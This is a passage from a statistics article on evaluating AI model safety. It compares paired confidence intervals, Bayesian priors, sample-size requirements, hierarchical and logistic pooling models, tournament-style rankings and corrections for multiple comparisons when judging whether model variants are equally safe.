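A more basic problem with the clustered standard error is that it is also zero when nothing fails. Suppose the 50 clean items were ten versions each of five scenarios. If the versions of a scenario always pass or fail together, the evaluator has effectively seen five clean items, and the 95% limit with a uniform prior is 39%. If the versions are unrelated, the limit is 5.7%. The evaluator cannot tell from 50 passes which case is closer to the truth.

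### Intervals for the difference between two models

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated two models answering the same items. They drew both success rates uniformly and usually made the correlation between the models positive, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Their Bayesian method draws 10,000 combinations of these values from the prior and weights each one by how well it predicts the observed table of passes and failures. On small samples, its intervals had much better coverage than any alternative. When they fixed the success rates instead, the normal interval did about as well as the Bayesian one if the two rates were equal, but worse if they differed.

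However, the alternatives, normal and bootstrap intervals, were weak. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, had already shown that the normal interval performs inadequately on paired data and had described better intervals. Later, Bonett and Price (2012), in *Adjusted Wald Confidence Interval for a Difference of Binomial Proportions*, found one that is easy to calculate by hand and performs about as well as the best of the others.

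The *Bonett-Price interval* is the ordinary paired interval with two imaginary items added, one counting against each model. With *b* and *c* discordant items out of *n*, the adjusted shares are

*p*(b) = (*b* + 1)/(*n* + 2) and *p*(c) = (*c* + 1)/(*n* + 2),

and the interval is

*p*(b) − *p*(c) ± 1.96 √( [*p*(b) + *p*(c) − (*p*(b) − *p*(c))²] / (*n* + 2) ).

In the running example, with *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, the adjusted interval runs from −2.1 to +8.0 points, compared with −1.4 to +7.4 for the unadjusted one. If the two models had agreed on all 100 prompts, the adjusted interval would run from −2.7 to +2.7 points, while the unadjusted one would again have no width.

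Arawjo compared this interval with the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues on simulated evaluations of up to 100 items. In one of his deliberately lopsided scenarios, which resembles a safety evaluation, both models pass the same 90% of items and one model alone fails another 8%.

| Method | Average coverage | Worst coverage | False positives | Real differences found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonett-Price | 97.9% | 91.7% | 1.2% | 20.4% |
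| Bayesian paired | 97.4% | 89.0% | 2.3% | 24.4% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 78.1% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 25.6% |

The bootstrap is a poor choice when items are few and failures are rare. It resamples only the observed items, so if a sample contains no disagreements, neither does any resample, and the interval has zero width. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for evaluations of fewer than 100 items.

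His preference for Bonett-Price over the Bayesian method is less well supported. He ran 300 simulations per scenario, so a coverage of about 90% is uncertain by 1.7 points either way, and the two methods' worst cases are only 2.7 points apart. On samples from real benchmarks, the methods did almost equally well on a score that combines an interval's width with its misses. The Bayesian method also found more of the real differences, and its false positive rate of 2.3% is still below the nominal 5%, so a safety team might reasonably prefer it.

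Arawjo also reports that the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 items, even though more data should help. The sampling is probably the cause. As the data become more precise, fewer of the 10,000 random combinations come near them, so a handful of draws determine the interval. A Bayesian test for pass/fail data in the same study had a similar problem, with false positives rising from 2.1% at 20 items to 9.4% at 100. The problem isn't inherent to Bayesian inference, because a uniform prior on the four cells of the paired table leads to the same verdicts as the mid-p McNemar test, which did well in simulations by Fagerland and colleagues. The posterior from that prior is also easy to sample from directly.

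### Why Arawjo's software is not Bayesian

Arawjo likes that Bayesian methods make better sense of small studies, can use earlier evidence, and produce the direct probabilities that people mistakenly read into confidence intervals. He still keeps his software frequentist because users find priors hard to construct, some of the Bayesian intervals he tested were too wide, many Bayesian methods need heavy computation, and some of his audience expects frequentist results.

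Computation is a weak objection for pass/fail safety data, because the posteriors come from standard distributions that a laptop can sample almost instantly. Excess width is no reason to prefer Bonett-Price either, since its average coverage was even further above 95%. Audience expectations are a practical matter, but the serious objection is the difficulty of choosing a prior, which gets worse as failures become rarer. Arawjo isn't dogmatic about these objections, and his software uses a Bayesian interval for differences between scores on a five-point scale because it performed best.

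His demonstration on real data shows that a small suite can settle little under any method. He wrote eight prompts for a small language model that sorts support tickets, and ran them all on 120 tickets to establish which was really best. In random samples of 20 tickets, the prompt with the highest score was an inferior one 43% of the time. His software, which uses Bonett-Price intervals and adjusts for comparing 28 pairs of prompts, ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of these samples, compared with 97% of samples of 80 tickets.

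### The running example with two priors

The earlier Bayesian figures for the running example relied on the normal approximation. An exact analysis puts a prior on the four cells of the paired table. The natural choice is a *Dirichlet* distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. The uniform version acts like one imaginary item in each cell, so the observed counts of 2, 1, 4 and 93 give a Dirichlet(3, 2, 5, 94) posterior. The quantity of interest is the third share (only the variant fails) minus the second (only the current model fails).

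An evaluator can calculate the three probabilities by drawing many sets of four shares from this distribution and counting how often the difference is above one point, within one point of zero, or below minus one point. The new variant is practically worse with probability 78%, equivalent with probability 17% and practically better with probability 5%. The rough figures were 81%, 15% and 4%, so the approximation was surprisingly close in this case.

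Now suppose the developer doubts that a routine update would change much. A prior worth 200 imaginary items could express this doubt, with the models disagreeing on four items, two in each direction. This prior is centred on no difference and has a standard deviation of one percentage point.

| Prior on the four cells | Practically worse | Equivalent | Practically better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 78% | 17% | 5% |
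| Sceptical | 48% | 50% | 2% |

The same 100 prompts raise the probability of equivalence from 3% to 17% under the uniform prior and lower it from 73% to 50% under the sceptical prior. The starting probability is low under the uniform prior because that prior spreads probability over differences as large as 100 points. An evaluator should therefore report the probability of equivalence before the data as well as after.

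Priors with the same centre and standard deviation can give different results. The normal prior in the previous section, like the sceptical Dirichlet prior, had a centre of zero and a standard deviation of one point, yet it gave only a 29% probability that the variant was worse. That calculation used the observed 5% rate of disagreement, which made the 100 prompts look noisy, so the estimate moved only a sixth of the way to the observed 3 points. The Dirichlet prior puts more weight on low rates of disagreement and pulls the rate down to 3%. This makes the prompts count as more precise, so the estimate moves a third of the way.

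Neither these analyses nor any frequentist test supports a conclusion at the 95% level. A developer who must choose a model should keep the current one unless the variant has other advantages, because the variant is far more likely to be worse than better under either prior. The results can't support certification, because the upper end of the 90% Bonett-Price interval is 7.2 points and a non-inferiority test based on it could rule out only a larger rise.

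### Where a prior might come from

A developer who doesn't want to invent a prior can base it on results from a related model. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) suggests using an older version of the model, or the base model of a fine-tune. Its method counts each earlier run as much as a new one. This can save a lot of computation when ranking models on mathematics problems. It is risky in a safety evaluation, because the base model's good record would count in favour of a fine-tune that may have lost the safe behaviour that produced that record. A developer could reduce the risk by counting each earlier run as a fraction of a new one, but would have to justify the fraction.

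A uniform prior can also be misleading. Hariri and colleagues place one on each item's success rate. If a model passes all five runs of an item, the estimated failure rate for that item is 1/7, or 14%. Over 100 such items, the estimate for the whole suite is still 14%, with a standard deviation of only 1.2 percentage points, although the model has passed all 500 runs. Hariri and colleagues prove that the uniform prior ranks models in the same order as plain averages, but the 14% is badly misleading as an estimate of the model's failure rate. A uniform prior on the overall failure rate avoids this problem because it adds two imaginary results to the whole suite instead of two to every item.

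### Two variants that never disagree

Two checkpoints of one model may well give the same result on every item, which the flat-prior normal calculation treats as certain equivalence. The uniform prior on the four cells gives a more sensible answer, and for a one-point ROPE there is a simple exact formula:

P(equivalent) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ⁺³.

Ten items without a disagreement give 12%, and 100 items give only 64%. It takes 296 to reach 95%.

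Identical results on 100 prompts are weak evidence that a variant is no worse than the current model. A variant that fails one extra prompt in every hundred, and is otherwise the same, would still match the current model on all 100 prompts 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37. An exact frequentist test can rule out that the variant is worse by a percentage point or more once 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05. This takes 299 identical results, almost the same number as the Bayesian method requires.

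The Bonett-Price interval is too narrow here. With no discordant items, the 90% interval fits inside the ROPE after only 231 items, but the imaginary variant would pass that check about 10% of the time, twice the intended error rate. An evaluator who sees no discordant items should use the exact calculation.

The sceptical prior requires 85 fewer items to reach a 95% probability of equivalence. The probability is 88% after 100 identical results and reaches 95% after 211. This reduction comes from the prior, so a regulator who doesn't share the developer's scepticism has no reason to accept it.

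### How many items a verdict needs

Usually the models will disagree on some items. If they disagree on 5%, as in the running example, and the disagreements split evenly, the standard error of the difference is √(0.05/*n*). For a 95% probability of equivalence under a flat prior, 1.96 standard errors must fit within one point, so

*n* = 0.05 × (1.96/0.01)² ≈ 1,920.

The uniform prior on the four cells raises this slightly, to about 1,950. TOST would need only about 1,350, since it uses 1.645 standard errors.

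These numbers are optimistic for both methods because they assume an observed difference of exactly zero. Two equally safe variants will usually differ a little in the sample. A developer needs about 4,300 items to have an 80% chance of reaching the equivalence verdict when the true difference is zero. This figure is the same for TOST and the Bayesian rule because only the nearer edge of the ROPE matters in such large samples.

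Large differences take fewer items to detect. The formula from the discussion of significance tests gives about 430 items for an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point gap. Showing with 95% probability that the variant is worse by more than one point takes about 760 items, because only two of the three points lie beyond the ROPE.

| Goal, with a one-point ROPE where one applies | Items needed |
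|---|---|
| Equivalence, if the models never disagree | 296 |
| Detecting a three-point gap, 80% of the time | 430 |
| Showing that a three-point gap exceeds one point, 80% of the time | 760 |
| Equivalence, if the observed difference is exactly zero | 1,920 |
| Equivalence of two equally safe variants, 80% of the time | 4,300 |

All rows except the top one assume disagreement on 5% of items and use the normal approximation, which is reasonable at these sample sizes. They also assume that items are independent, so a suite with ten versions of each scenario may need several times as many items.

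Developers can easily get these numbers wrong by a factor of two. Kotawala tried five common formulas and programs for planning sample sizes. Three of them, including G\*Power, give the number of items per model for two separate samples. A developer who adapts that number to paired data by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the models' results gets only about half the items needed. In the running example, the correlation is 0.45, and this shortcut gives 200 items instead of 430.

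Few safety suites contain thousands of independent items, so a developer who wants to certify that two variants are equivalent will usually need a wider margin or evidence from outside the suite, such as results pooled from several suites.

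## Does the hierarchical model carry over to many variants and several safety suites?

A developer with a small safety suite can try to compensate by pooling, which uses results from other suites or variants to inform each estimate, as in the hierarchical model for classifiers. But Corani and colleagues built that model to compare two classifiers, retrained many times on about 50 data sets. The developer is more likely to have a dozen finished variants, five suites and very few failures.

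### Which assumptions survive

Finished models need no retraining, so the hierarchical model can omit ρ, the correlation between cross-validation results. It must instead include the correlation between runs of one prompt or versions of one scenario, which is easier to handle because the evaluator can estimate it from the results. To judge a fine-tuning recipe and not just one model made with it, a developer would still need several training runs per recipe.

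The assumption of normal noise does not carry over. Corani and colleagues justify it by the central limit theorem, because each score averages over many test cases, but that reasoning breaks down when failures are rare. The classifier model also estimates the noise in each data set from the scatter among 100 cross-validation results. A suite on which two variants never disagree has no scatter, so its noise can't be estimated this way.

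The small number of suites is a harder problem. Suppose an evaluator knew the true difference between two variants on each of five suites, and these differences had a standard deviation of 2 points. If such differences follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation across all similar suites would run from 1.2 to 5.7 points. With 54 suites, it would run from 1.7 to 2.5. This spread determines how strongly the model pools, so with five suites the prior strongly affects the result. With only two, the posterior for the spread falls off so slowly that it depends mostly on where the analyst cuts off the prior. In simulations by Corani and colleagues, shrinkage reduced errors even with five data sets, but they never tested the model's verdicts with fewer than ten.

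The hierarchical model also treats the data sets as draws from one population, which means that, before seeing any results, the analyst has no reason to expect a larger difference on one data set than on another. This assumption is tolerable for a public collection of classification problems but much harder to accept for suites on chemical weapons, flattery and cheating at programming tasks, especially if the developer has just fine-tuned the AI model on chemistry papers.

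It is also unclear what "the next data set" would be. Someone who chooses a classifier will use it on new data, so they need a forecast for the next data set. A developer usually has a fixed list of dangers to check, and a forecast for an unspecified further danger doesn't help them decide whether to release a model. Three suites that all test resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) could reasonably count as one population, but suites that test different dangers should get separate verdicts.

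Comparing many variants across several safety suites requires a different model, but that model still estimates many related quantities together and weights each one according to the strength of its data.

### A logistic model for safety results

The replacement works with the log-odds of failure, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which can take any value, while *p* itself always stays between 0 and 1. For a variant *v* and an item *i* from suite *s*, the model is

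log-odds of failure = μ + *a*(*v*) + *b*(*s*) + *c*(*v*, *s*) + *d*(*i*) + *e*(*v*, *i*),

and each run is a weighted coin toss with the resulting probability.

| Term | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| μ | The general level of failure |
| *a*(*v*) | How unsafe the variant is overall |
| *b*(*s*) | How often variants fail on this suite |
| *c*(*v*, *s*) | Whether the variant does worse on this suite than its overall record suggests |
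| *d*(*i*) | How easily this item makes any variant fail |
| *e*(*v*, *i*) | Whether this variant has a particular weakness on this item |

The analyst pools the values of *a* by treating them as draws from a normal distribution centred on zero and estimating its spread, and does the same for *c*, *d* and *e*. If the suites test different dangers, *b* is better left unpooled, with a separate wide prior for each suite. The last term needs several runs per item, because a single failure could reflect either a stable weakness in the variant or bad luck.

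The item effects *d* make comparisons between variants paired, because variants that answer the same prompt share its effect. Some safety researchers already use item effects. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) includes one for each prompt when it compares ways of accessing an AI model, and fits separate statistical models to its two benchmarks, BBQ (on social bias) and SafetyBench.

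Leaving out the interactions can make the results look much too certain. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of scientific papers, and found that the best human reviewer was factually correct more often than GPT-5.2. A paired test on per-paper averages gave *p* = 0.046, while a logistic model of the individual comments gave *p* < 0.001. The study attributes the change to greater statistical power. But the logistic model has an effect for each reviewer and each paper and none for the combination, so it counts ten comments by one reviewer on one paper as ten separate pieces of evidence. If GPT-5.2 misunderstood a paper, several of its comments would be wrong for the same reason. A variant that has trouble with one scenario would likewise fail several versions of it.

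The ROPE has to apply to failure rates, because the same shift in log-odds can be trivial on one suite and serious on another. A shift of 0.5 raises a failure rate from 4% to 6.4%, or from 40% to 52%.

Converting log-odds back into an average failure rate also requires averaging over the item effects. Suppose a typical item has a 4% risk of failure and the item effects have a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale. The average failure rate is then about 12%, because the few high-risk items raise the average far more than the low-risk items lower it. An evaluator who set the item effect to zero would report 4%.

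### From posterior draws to a ranking

A sampler returns several thousand draws from the posterior, each a complete set of values for all the terms. The evaluator can use them as follows:

1. For each draw, calculate every variant's failure rate on a suite by averaging over its items. To predict the rate on similar items that nobody has tested, average over new item effects drawn from the estimated distribution.
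2. Subtract the current model's rate from each variant's and note whether the difference lies above, inside or below the ROPE.
3. Order the variants by failure rate.
4. Count. A variant's share of first places is the probability that it is the safest, and the share of draws in which its difference lies inside the ROPE is the probability that it is equivalent to the current model.

These probabilities show which neighbours on a list are interchangeable, but the variant most likely to be safest is not always the best choice. Suppose variant A failed 3 of 100 items and variant B failed none of 20. With uniform priors and no pooling, B has a 54% probability of being safer. Yet B's expected failure rate is higher (4.5% against 3.9%), and its true rate has an 11% chance of exceeding 10%, compared with 0.7% for A. B ranks first slightly more often because it was tested on so few items. A developer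 should choose by expected harm and use the rank probabilities only to describe the uncertainty.

### HiBayES and its examples

HiBayES, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, is the best-known attempt to apply hierarchical Bayesian models to AI evaluation. Luettgau and colleagues present it with three worked examples, none of which concerns safety behaviour.

The first concerns Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimates its accuracy at 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). Averaging all the answers would give an overall score of about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. The hierarchical model's overall estimate is midway between the two accuracies, which is more sensible, but simply averaging the two percentages would give a similar figure.

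The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. The t-tests and the hierarchical model both show GPT-4o ahead on BoolQ, a reading benchmark, and on DS-1000, a coding benchmark, where the hierarchical model's 95% intervals are 47% to 53% for GPT-4o and 34% to 40% for Claude. With this much data, pooling changed almost nothing, since an ordinary 95% interval for a score of 37% on 1,000 questions also runs from 34% to 40%. Luettgau and colleagues note that their intervals are wider than the ordinary standard errors and credit pooling with preventing overconfidence, but their intervals cover 95%, while one standard error either side of a score covers only about 68%. The hierarchical model for this example has no item effects either, so it doesn't account for Claude and GPT-4o answering the same questions.

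The third example is the most useful for safety work. Four models attempted each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a test of AI agents, about ten times. Two of the models ran at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks the attempts either all succeeded or all failed, a pattern that a standard binomial model fits badly. Luettgau and colleagues replaced the binomial model with a *beta-binomial* model, which gives each set of attempts its own success probability. It scored better on WAIC, a measure of how well a statistical model should predict new data. More reasoning helped o3-mini on tasks of every difficulty, but did not clearly help o1 on the hard ones. Safety scenarios that an AI model nearly always or nearly never fails would also need a beta-binomial model.

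Luettgau and colleagues claim but don't show that HiBayES gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. The example they call low-data has about ten attempts per task, but 11,650 observations in total and at least 789 per model. A proper test would fit the hierarchical model to a small part of a large data set and check the result against the rest. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) ran a similar test for single AI systems. It fitted a mixture of beta distributions to 5 trials per task, and the estimated chance of at least one success in several attempts stayed close to the result from 80 trials. This is encouraging for benchmarks with many tasks, but it does not test whether pooling ranks similar variants correctly.

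### Overlapping intervals are not evidence of equivalence

HiBayES also includes a rule for comparing two models by their 95% highest-density intervals. If the intervals don't overlap, the models differ. If they overlap partly, the result is inconclusive. If the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one, the models are equivalent. Luettgau and colleagues call this a great advantage over significance tests.

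The rule fails badly on small samples. Suppose two models each pass all ten prompts. With a uniform prior, the interval for each model's failure rate runs from 0 to 24%. Because the intervals are identical, the rule declares the models equivalent. But the probability that their failure rates are within one percentage point of each other is only 11%.

Collecting less data can even help a model pass. If the current model fails 40 of 1,000 items, its interval runs from about 3% to 5%. A new variant that fails one of 20 has an interval from 0.3% to 21%, which contains the current model's interval, so the variant counts as equivalent. If it were tested on 1,000 items, its interval would be narrow, and it would pass only if its score were almost exactly the same as the current model's.

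The rule can also miss a clear difference. In the earlier example, two models shared 20 failures out of 200 items, and the second failed six more. Their intervals overlap heavily, although McNemar's exact test gives *p* = 0.03. These problems come from the rule, not the hierarchical model. The same posterior draws also give the probability that the difference lies inside a ROPE, and an evaluator who uses HiBayES should report that probability.

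### The mixed models in the NIST report

A *mixed model* has much the same structure as a hierarchical model, but analysts usually fit it without a prior, by choosing the values that make the data most probable. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend such models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the full report behind NIST's distinction between accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy on similar questions. They used simulated data and the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages).

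For generalized accuracy, the mixed model gave nearly the same estimates as simple averages but narrower intervals. For accuracy on the benchmark itself, the usual formula (the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √*n*) gave intervals that were too wide, because it includes uncertainty from sampling questions even though the benchmark's questions are fixed.

The mixed model also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. A set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and one about spotting invalid arguments. Scores varied more between questions on the table task and more between repeated answers on the argument task. Adding questions would therefore do more to make the score precise on the first task, and repeating runs would do more on the second.

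The item effects can also reveal problems in the benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

NIST says the narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions and on a well-specified model. Both are easier to check on a benchmark with many right and wrong answers. On a safety suite where most items never produce a failure, one can barely tell from the data whether an item has a 1% risk or a 0.1% risk. The predicted failure rate on new items then depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution of risk across items.

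### How pooling can hide an unsafe variant

Suppose a developer tests twelve variants on 100 items each. The variants fail 4% of items on average, and earlier batches suggest that their true failure rates have a standard deviation of one percentage point. One variant fails 12% of its items.

At a rate of 4%, the chance error in a score on 100 items is √(0.04 × 0.96/100), or 1.96 points. The shrinkage formula therefore gives the variant's own result a weight of 1/(1 + 1.96²) = 0.21, and the estimate is

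0.21 × 12% + 0.79 × 4% ≈ 5.7%.

A beta distribution with the same mean and spread gives the same estimate, with a 95% interval from 3.8% to 7.9%. The Wilson interval for the variant's own result runs from 7.0% to 19.8%. The two intervals barely overlap, and a developer with a limit of 8% would ship the variant if they used the first interval but not if they used the second.

If the true rates follow that beta distribution, 5.7% is the right answer. In about 3% of batches of twelve, at least one variant will fail 12 or more items, and most of the excess will be bad luck. A developer who discarded every such variant would often throw away a good one.

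The estimate is wrong if training occasionally breaks a variant in a way the distribution doesn't allow for. Suppose one variant in 50 is broken and has a true failure rate of 12%. A score of 12% is about 72 times as likely from a broken variant as from an ordinary one, so a variant with that score has a 59% chance of being broken and an expected failure rate of 9.4%. If only one in 1,000 is broken, the chance drops to 7% and the expected failure rate to 6.1%. The developer can't tell from the other eleven variants' results which case is closer to the truth.

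The 5.7% also depends on where the spread of one point came from. If the other eleven variants failed 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 items, the spread estimated from these twelve results alone is 2.1 points, largely because of the bad variant, and that variant's estimated failure rate rises to 8.2%. But even when the true spread is one point, the scores in about a third of batches will vary no more than chance predicts. A simple estimate of the spread is then zero, and every variant gets the same estimated failure rate. A full Bayesian analysis avoids this by averaging over all plausible spreads, which is an advantage over a mixed model when there are only a dozen variants.

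But the hierarchical model needs a prior for the spread between variants, and the choice can undo the model's advantage. In their comparison of two models, Luettgau and colleagues used a prior that puts 95% of its probability on spreads below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. With thousands of answers, it did no visible harm. In the batch of twelve, a spread of 0.1 corresponds to 0.4 percentage points and would shrink the 12% to 4.3%. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of AI-written explanations, used a far wider prior for the spread between its test items, with half the probability above 1.9. If the prior on the spread between variants were that wide, the estimated spread would depend mostly on the data. Software defaults are therefore worth checking before anyone relies on a pooled safety estimate.

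### Testing the remedies

One remedy is the heavy-tailed Student distribution from the classifier model. We can test how much it helps by recalculating the estimate for the bad variant under several distributions, all centred on 4% with a scale of one percentage point. The recalculated estimates use exact binomial probabilities, so the normal distribution gives 5.4% where the formula gave 5.7%.

| Assumed distribution of true rates | Estimated failure rate | Probability that the rate exceeds 10% |
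|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.4% | almost 0 |
| Student, ν = 4 | 6.8% | 8% |
| Student, ν = 1 (Cauchy) | 9.6% | 42% |
| No pooling, uniform prior | 12.7% | 79% |

Heavy tails clearly help, but the amount depends on ν, and twelve variants provide very little information about ν. The flexible prior of Corani and colleagues allows the average ν to range from 3 to 100, which spans most of the gap between the first two rows. The heaviest tails also help less with a moderately unsafe variant. One that failed 8% of items, twice the average, would still be shrunk to an estimate of 5.8% under the Cauchy distribution.

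Another remedy is to group the variants by training method and shrink each variant's estimate towards the average of its own group. If the bad variant is one of three made with a new method, and the other two each failed 9%, the group average is 10% and the estimate becomes 10.2%. Grouping works when the method causes the danger. If the other two failed 3% each, the group average is 6% and the estimate is 6.9%, so most of the excess disappears again. If the variant is alone in its group, it has no others to pool with. The developer also has to fix the groups in advance, because it is tempting to find a reason afterwards to group the worst variant with better ones.

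The simplest protection is to publish the unpooled results next to the pooled ones. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) did this when comparing two ways of combining human and AI judgements on ten data sets, with a ROPE of one point either way. Pooled over all ten, one method was 4.45 points more accurate, and the probability that the gain exceeded one point was 100%. On individual data sets, the gain ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 points, and for a set of beer reviews the probability that it exceeded one point was no higher than 50%.

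More testing can show whether the pooled or the unpooled estimate is right. On 400 new items, a variant with a true failure rate of 5.7% would fail about 23, and one with a true rate of 12% would fail about 48, so chance would rarely make one look like the other. A large disagreement between the two estimates is therefore a good reason to retest. Until then, a developer deciding on a release should use the unpooled result for any variant that stands out, because an unnecessary retest does little harm.

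### Ranking by wins

A different way to pool many models is to ignore the size of the differences and count wins. Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, adapts a model that statisticians use to rank players in a tournament. Each algorithm *i* has a strength *w*ᵢ, and the probability that it beats algorithm *j* on a data set is

P(*i* beats *j*) = *w*ᵢ/(*w*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ).

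The log-strengths come from a normal distribution whose spread the model estimates, so the strengths shrink towards each other. Wainer ranks the algorithms by their average log-strength and sets the ROPE at a 45% to 55% chance of winning. He admits that these limits are somewhat arbitrary, but they apply to any kind of score. The analysis also works when an algorithm has no result for a data set.

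Wainer tried the method on 16 classifiers and 132 data sets, and on smaller samples from them. Ten samples, each with five classifiers and 20 data sets, gave 100 pairs to compare. The method declared a difference in 40 pairs that Demšar's mean-rank procedure had left undecided, and missed no difference that the procedure had found. Compared with separate Wilcoxon tests, it found 21 additional differences and missed one. To see whether the model was accurate, Wainer checked its forecasts on ten new data sets per sample. Its 90% ranges for the probability of winning contained the actual share of wins only 39% of the time.

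Wainer concludes that the ranges are too narrow, but the check exaggerates the problem because a share of wins on ten data sets is very noisy. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have passed only about half the time. More worryingly, the model's uncertainty about the difference between two classifiers shrank when others were added to the comparison, which surprised Wainer. This is probably because the model treats every pairing as an independent match. Sixteen classifiers on one data set produce 16 scores but 120 matches, so each score is used in 15 matches. Twelve variants on five suites would produce 60 scores and 330 matches.

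The method also shares a flaw with average ranks. In the earlier example, models A and B had won ten suites each, and a developer then added three slightly worse copies of A to the comparison. A beats its copies on every suite, and those wins raise its estimated strength. Fitting the formula to these results gives A an 85% chance of beating B on the next suite, although the two are still tied head to head. Wainer's prior would lower this only slightly. In his tests, adding classifiers made little difference to the estimated chance of winning, but he drew them at random, and a leaderboard with many variants from one developer is not a random sample.

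The logistic model is better for failure rates, which evaluators can compare directly within a suite, because it uses the size of each lead. The tournament model is more useful for human preferences between two answers, where the data show only which answer won.

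## Does the Bayesian method remove the need to correct for many comparisons and early stopping?

Twelve variants make 66 pairs. If all twelve are equally safe and a developer tests every pair at the 5% level, an average of 3.3 pairs will differ significantly by luck. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 72%. It would be 97% if the 66 tests were independent, but they share variants, so a variant that scores unusually high or low by chance tends to cause several false alarms at once.

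Frequentists correct for many comparisons by demanding stronger evidence from each test. Many Bayesians say they don't need this correction, or one for stopping an evaluation early. Both claims are right under certain priors, but not under the flat prior used in most of the earlier examples.

### Four corrections

The *Bonferroni* correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 66 tests, a pair needs a p-value below 0.05/66, or 0.00076, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. Meeting this stricter threshold takes much more data. Even if every discordant item goes against the same variant, McNemar's exact test needs at least 12 of them instead of six. Detecting a three-point gap 80% of the time would take about 970 items instead of 430.

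Holm's correction is never worse than Bonferroni's and often finds slightly more significant differences. The developer sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/66, the next with 0.05/65 and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold.

*Shaffer's* correction also uses logic. If variants A and B differ, a third variant C can't be equal to both. With three variants, then, at most one of the remaining two null hypotheses can be true once the developer has rejected the first, so neither needs a stricter threshold than 0.05. Here are the thresholds for three made-up p-values:

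| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Shaffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| 0.030 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 0.040 | 0.017 | not reached | 0.050 |

Shaffer's procedure finds all three differences, while Bonferroni and Holm each find only one. Its advantage is smaller with twelve variants. After the first rejection, Shaffer's threshold is 0.05/55 for the next eleven pairs, while Holm's starts at 0.05/65.

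The *Romano-Wolf* correction estimates from the data how strongly the tests are related. The developer resamples the items many times, keeping all the variants' results on an item together, and shifts the results so that no pair differs on average. The largest standardised difference in each resample shows how large a difference chance alone can produce among the 66 pairs. A pair counts as different if its observed standardised difference exceeds 95% of these maxima. The developer then removes the pairs that passed and repeats the test on the rest with a lower threshold.

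Arawjo simulated these corrections and several others on evaluations with 3 to 20 models. He also tried them on samples from real benchmarks, with three or five models. These are his results for pass/fail data:

| Correction | Any false alarm, simulated | Best model beats all others, simulated | Best model beats all others, real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 12.0% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 13.4% |
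| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 15.1% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 14.3% |
| Nemenyi (average ranks) | 0.0% | 7.8% | 6.0% |

He recommends Romano-Wolf for 30 or more items and Shaffer for fewer, except when the data are lopsided. If any model's rarer outcome occurs fewer than five times, Shaffer is safer for all the comparisons. This exception will usually apply to a safety suite. A variant with a 4% failure rate has a 63% chance of failing fewer than five of 100 items, so a batch of twelve variants will nearly always include at least one that does. Shaffer is therefore the sensible default here, and average ranks are again the worst choice.

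For intervals, Arawjo recommends the *Šidák* correction, which is almost the same as Bonferroni's. With 66 pairs, it requires 99.92% intervals. In the running example, the Bonett-Price interval for the rise in the failure rate would widen from between −2.1 and +8.0 points to between −5.7 and +11.6.

A developer who makes fewer claims needs a much smaller correction. Comparing eleven new variants only with the current release takes eleven tests, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0045. The developer has to choose these comparisons before seeing the results, as Kotawala does when separating claims about neighbours on a leaderboard from claims about all pairs.

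### Pooling as a replacement

The best-known Bayesian reply is *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, by Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012). A classical correction leaves the estimates unchanged and widens their intervals, whereas pooling shrinks the estimated differences, so fewer stand out. Gelman, Hill and Yajima care less about rejecting a true null hypothesis because they doubt that differences are ever exactly zero. They worry more about claiming a difference in the wrong direction or greatly exaggerating its size, and pooling reduces both errors.

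In the simplified model from earlier, the strength of this built-in correction depends on the weight *w*. Pooling multiplies the observed difference between two variants by *w* but its standard error only by √*w*, so the ratio of the difference to its standard error shrinks to √*w* times its original value. A 95% credible interval therefore excludes zero only if the original ratio exceeds 1.96/√*w*.

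The table applies this to variants that fail about 4% of 100 items, so that each score has a standard error of 1.96 points.

| Spread of the true failure rates | Weight *w* | Standard errors needed for a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.21 | 4.3 |
| 2 points | 0.51 | 2.7 |
| 6 points | 0.90 | 2.1 |
| Bonferroni with 66 pairs | – | 3.4 |
| No correction | – | 1.96 |

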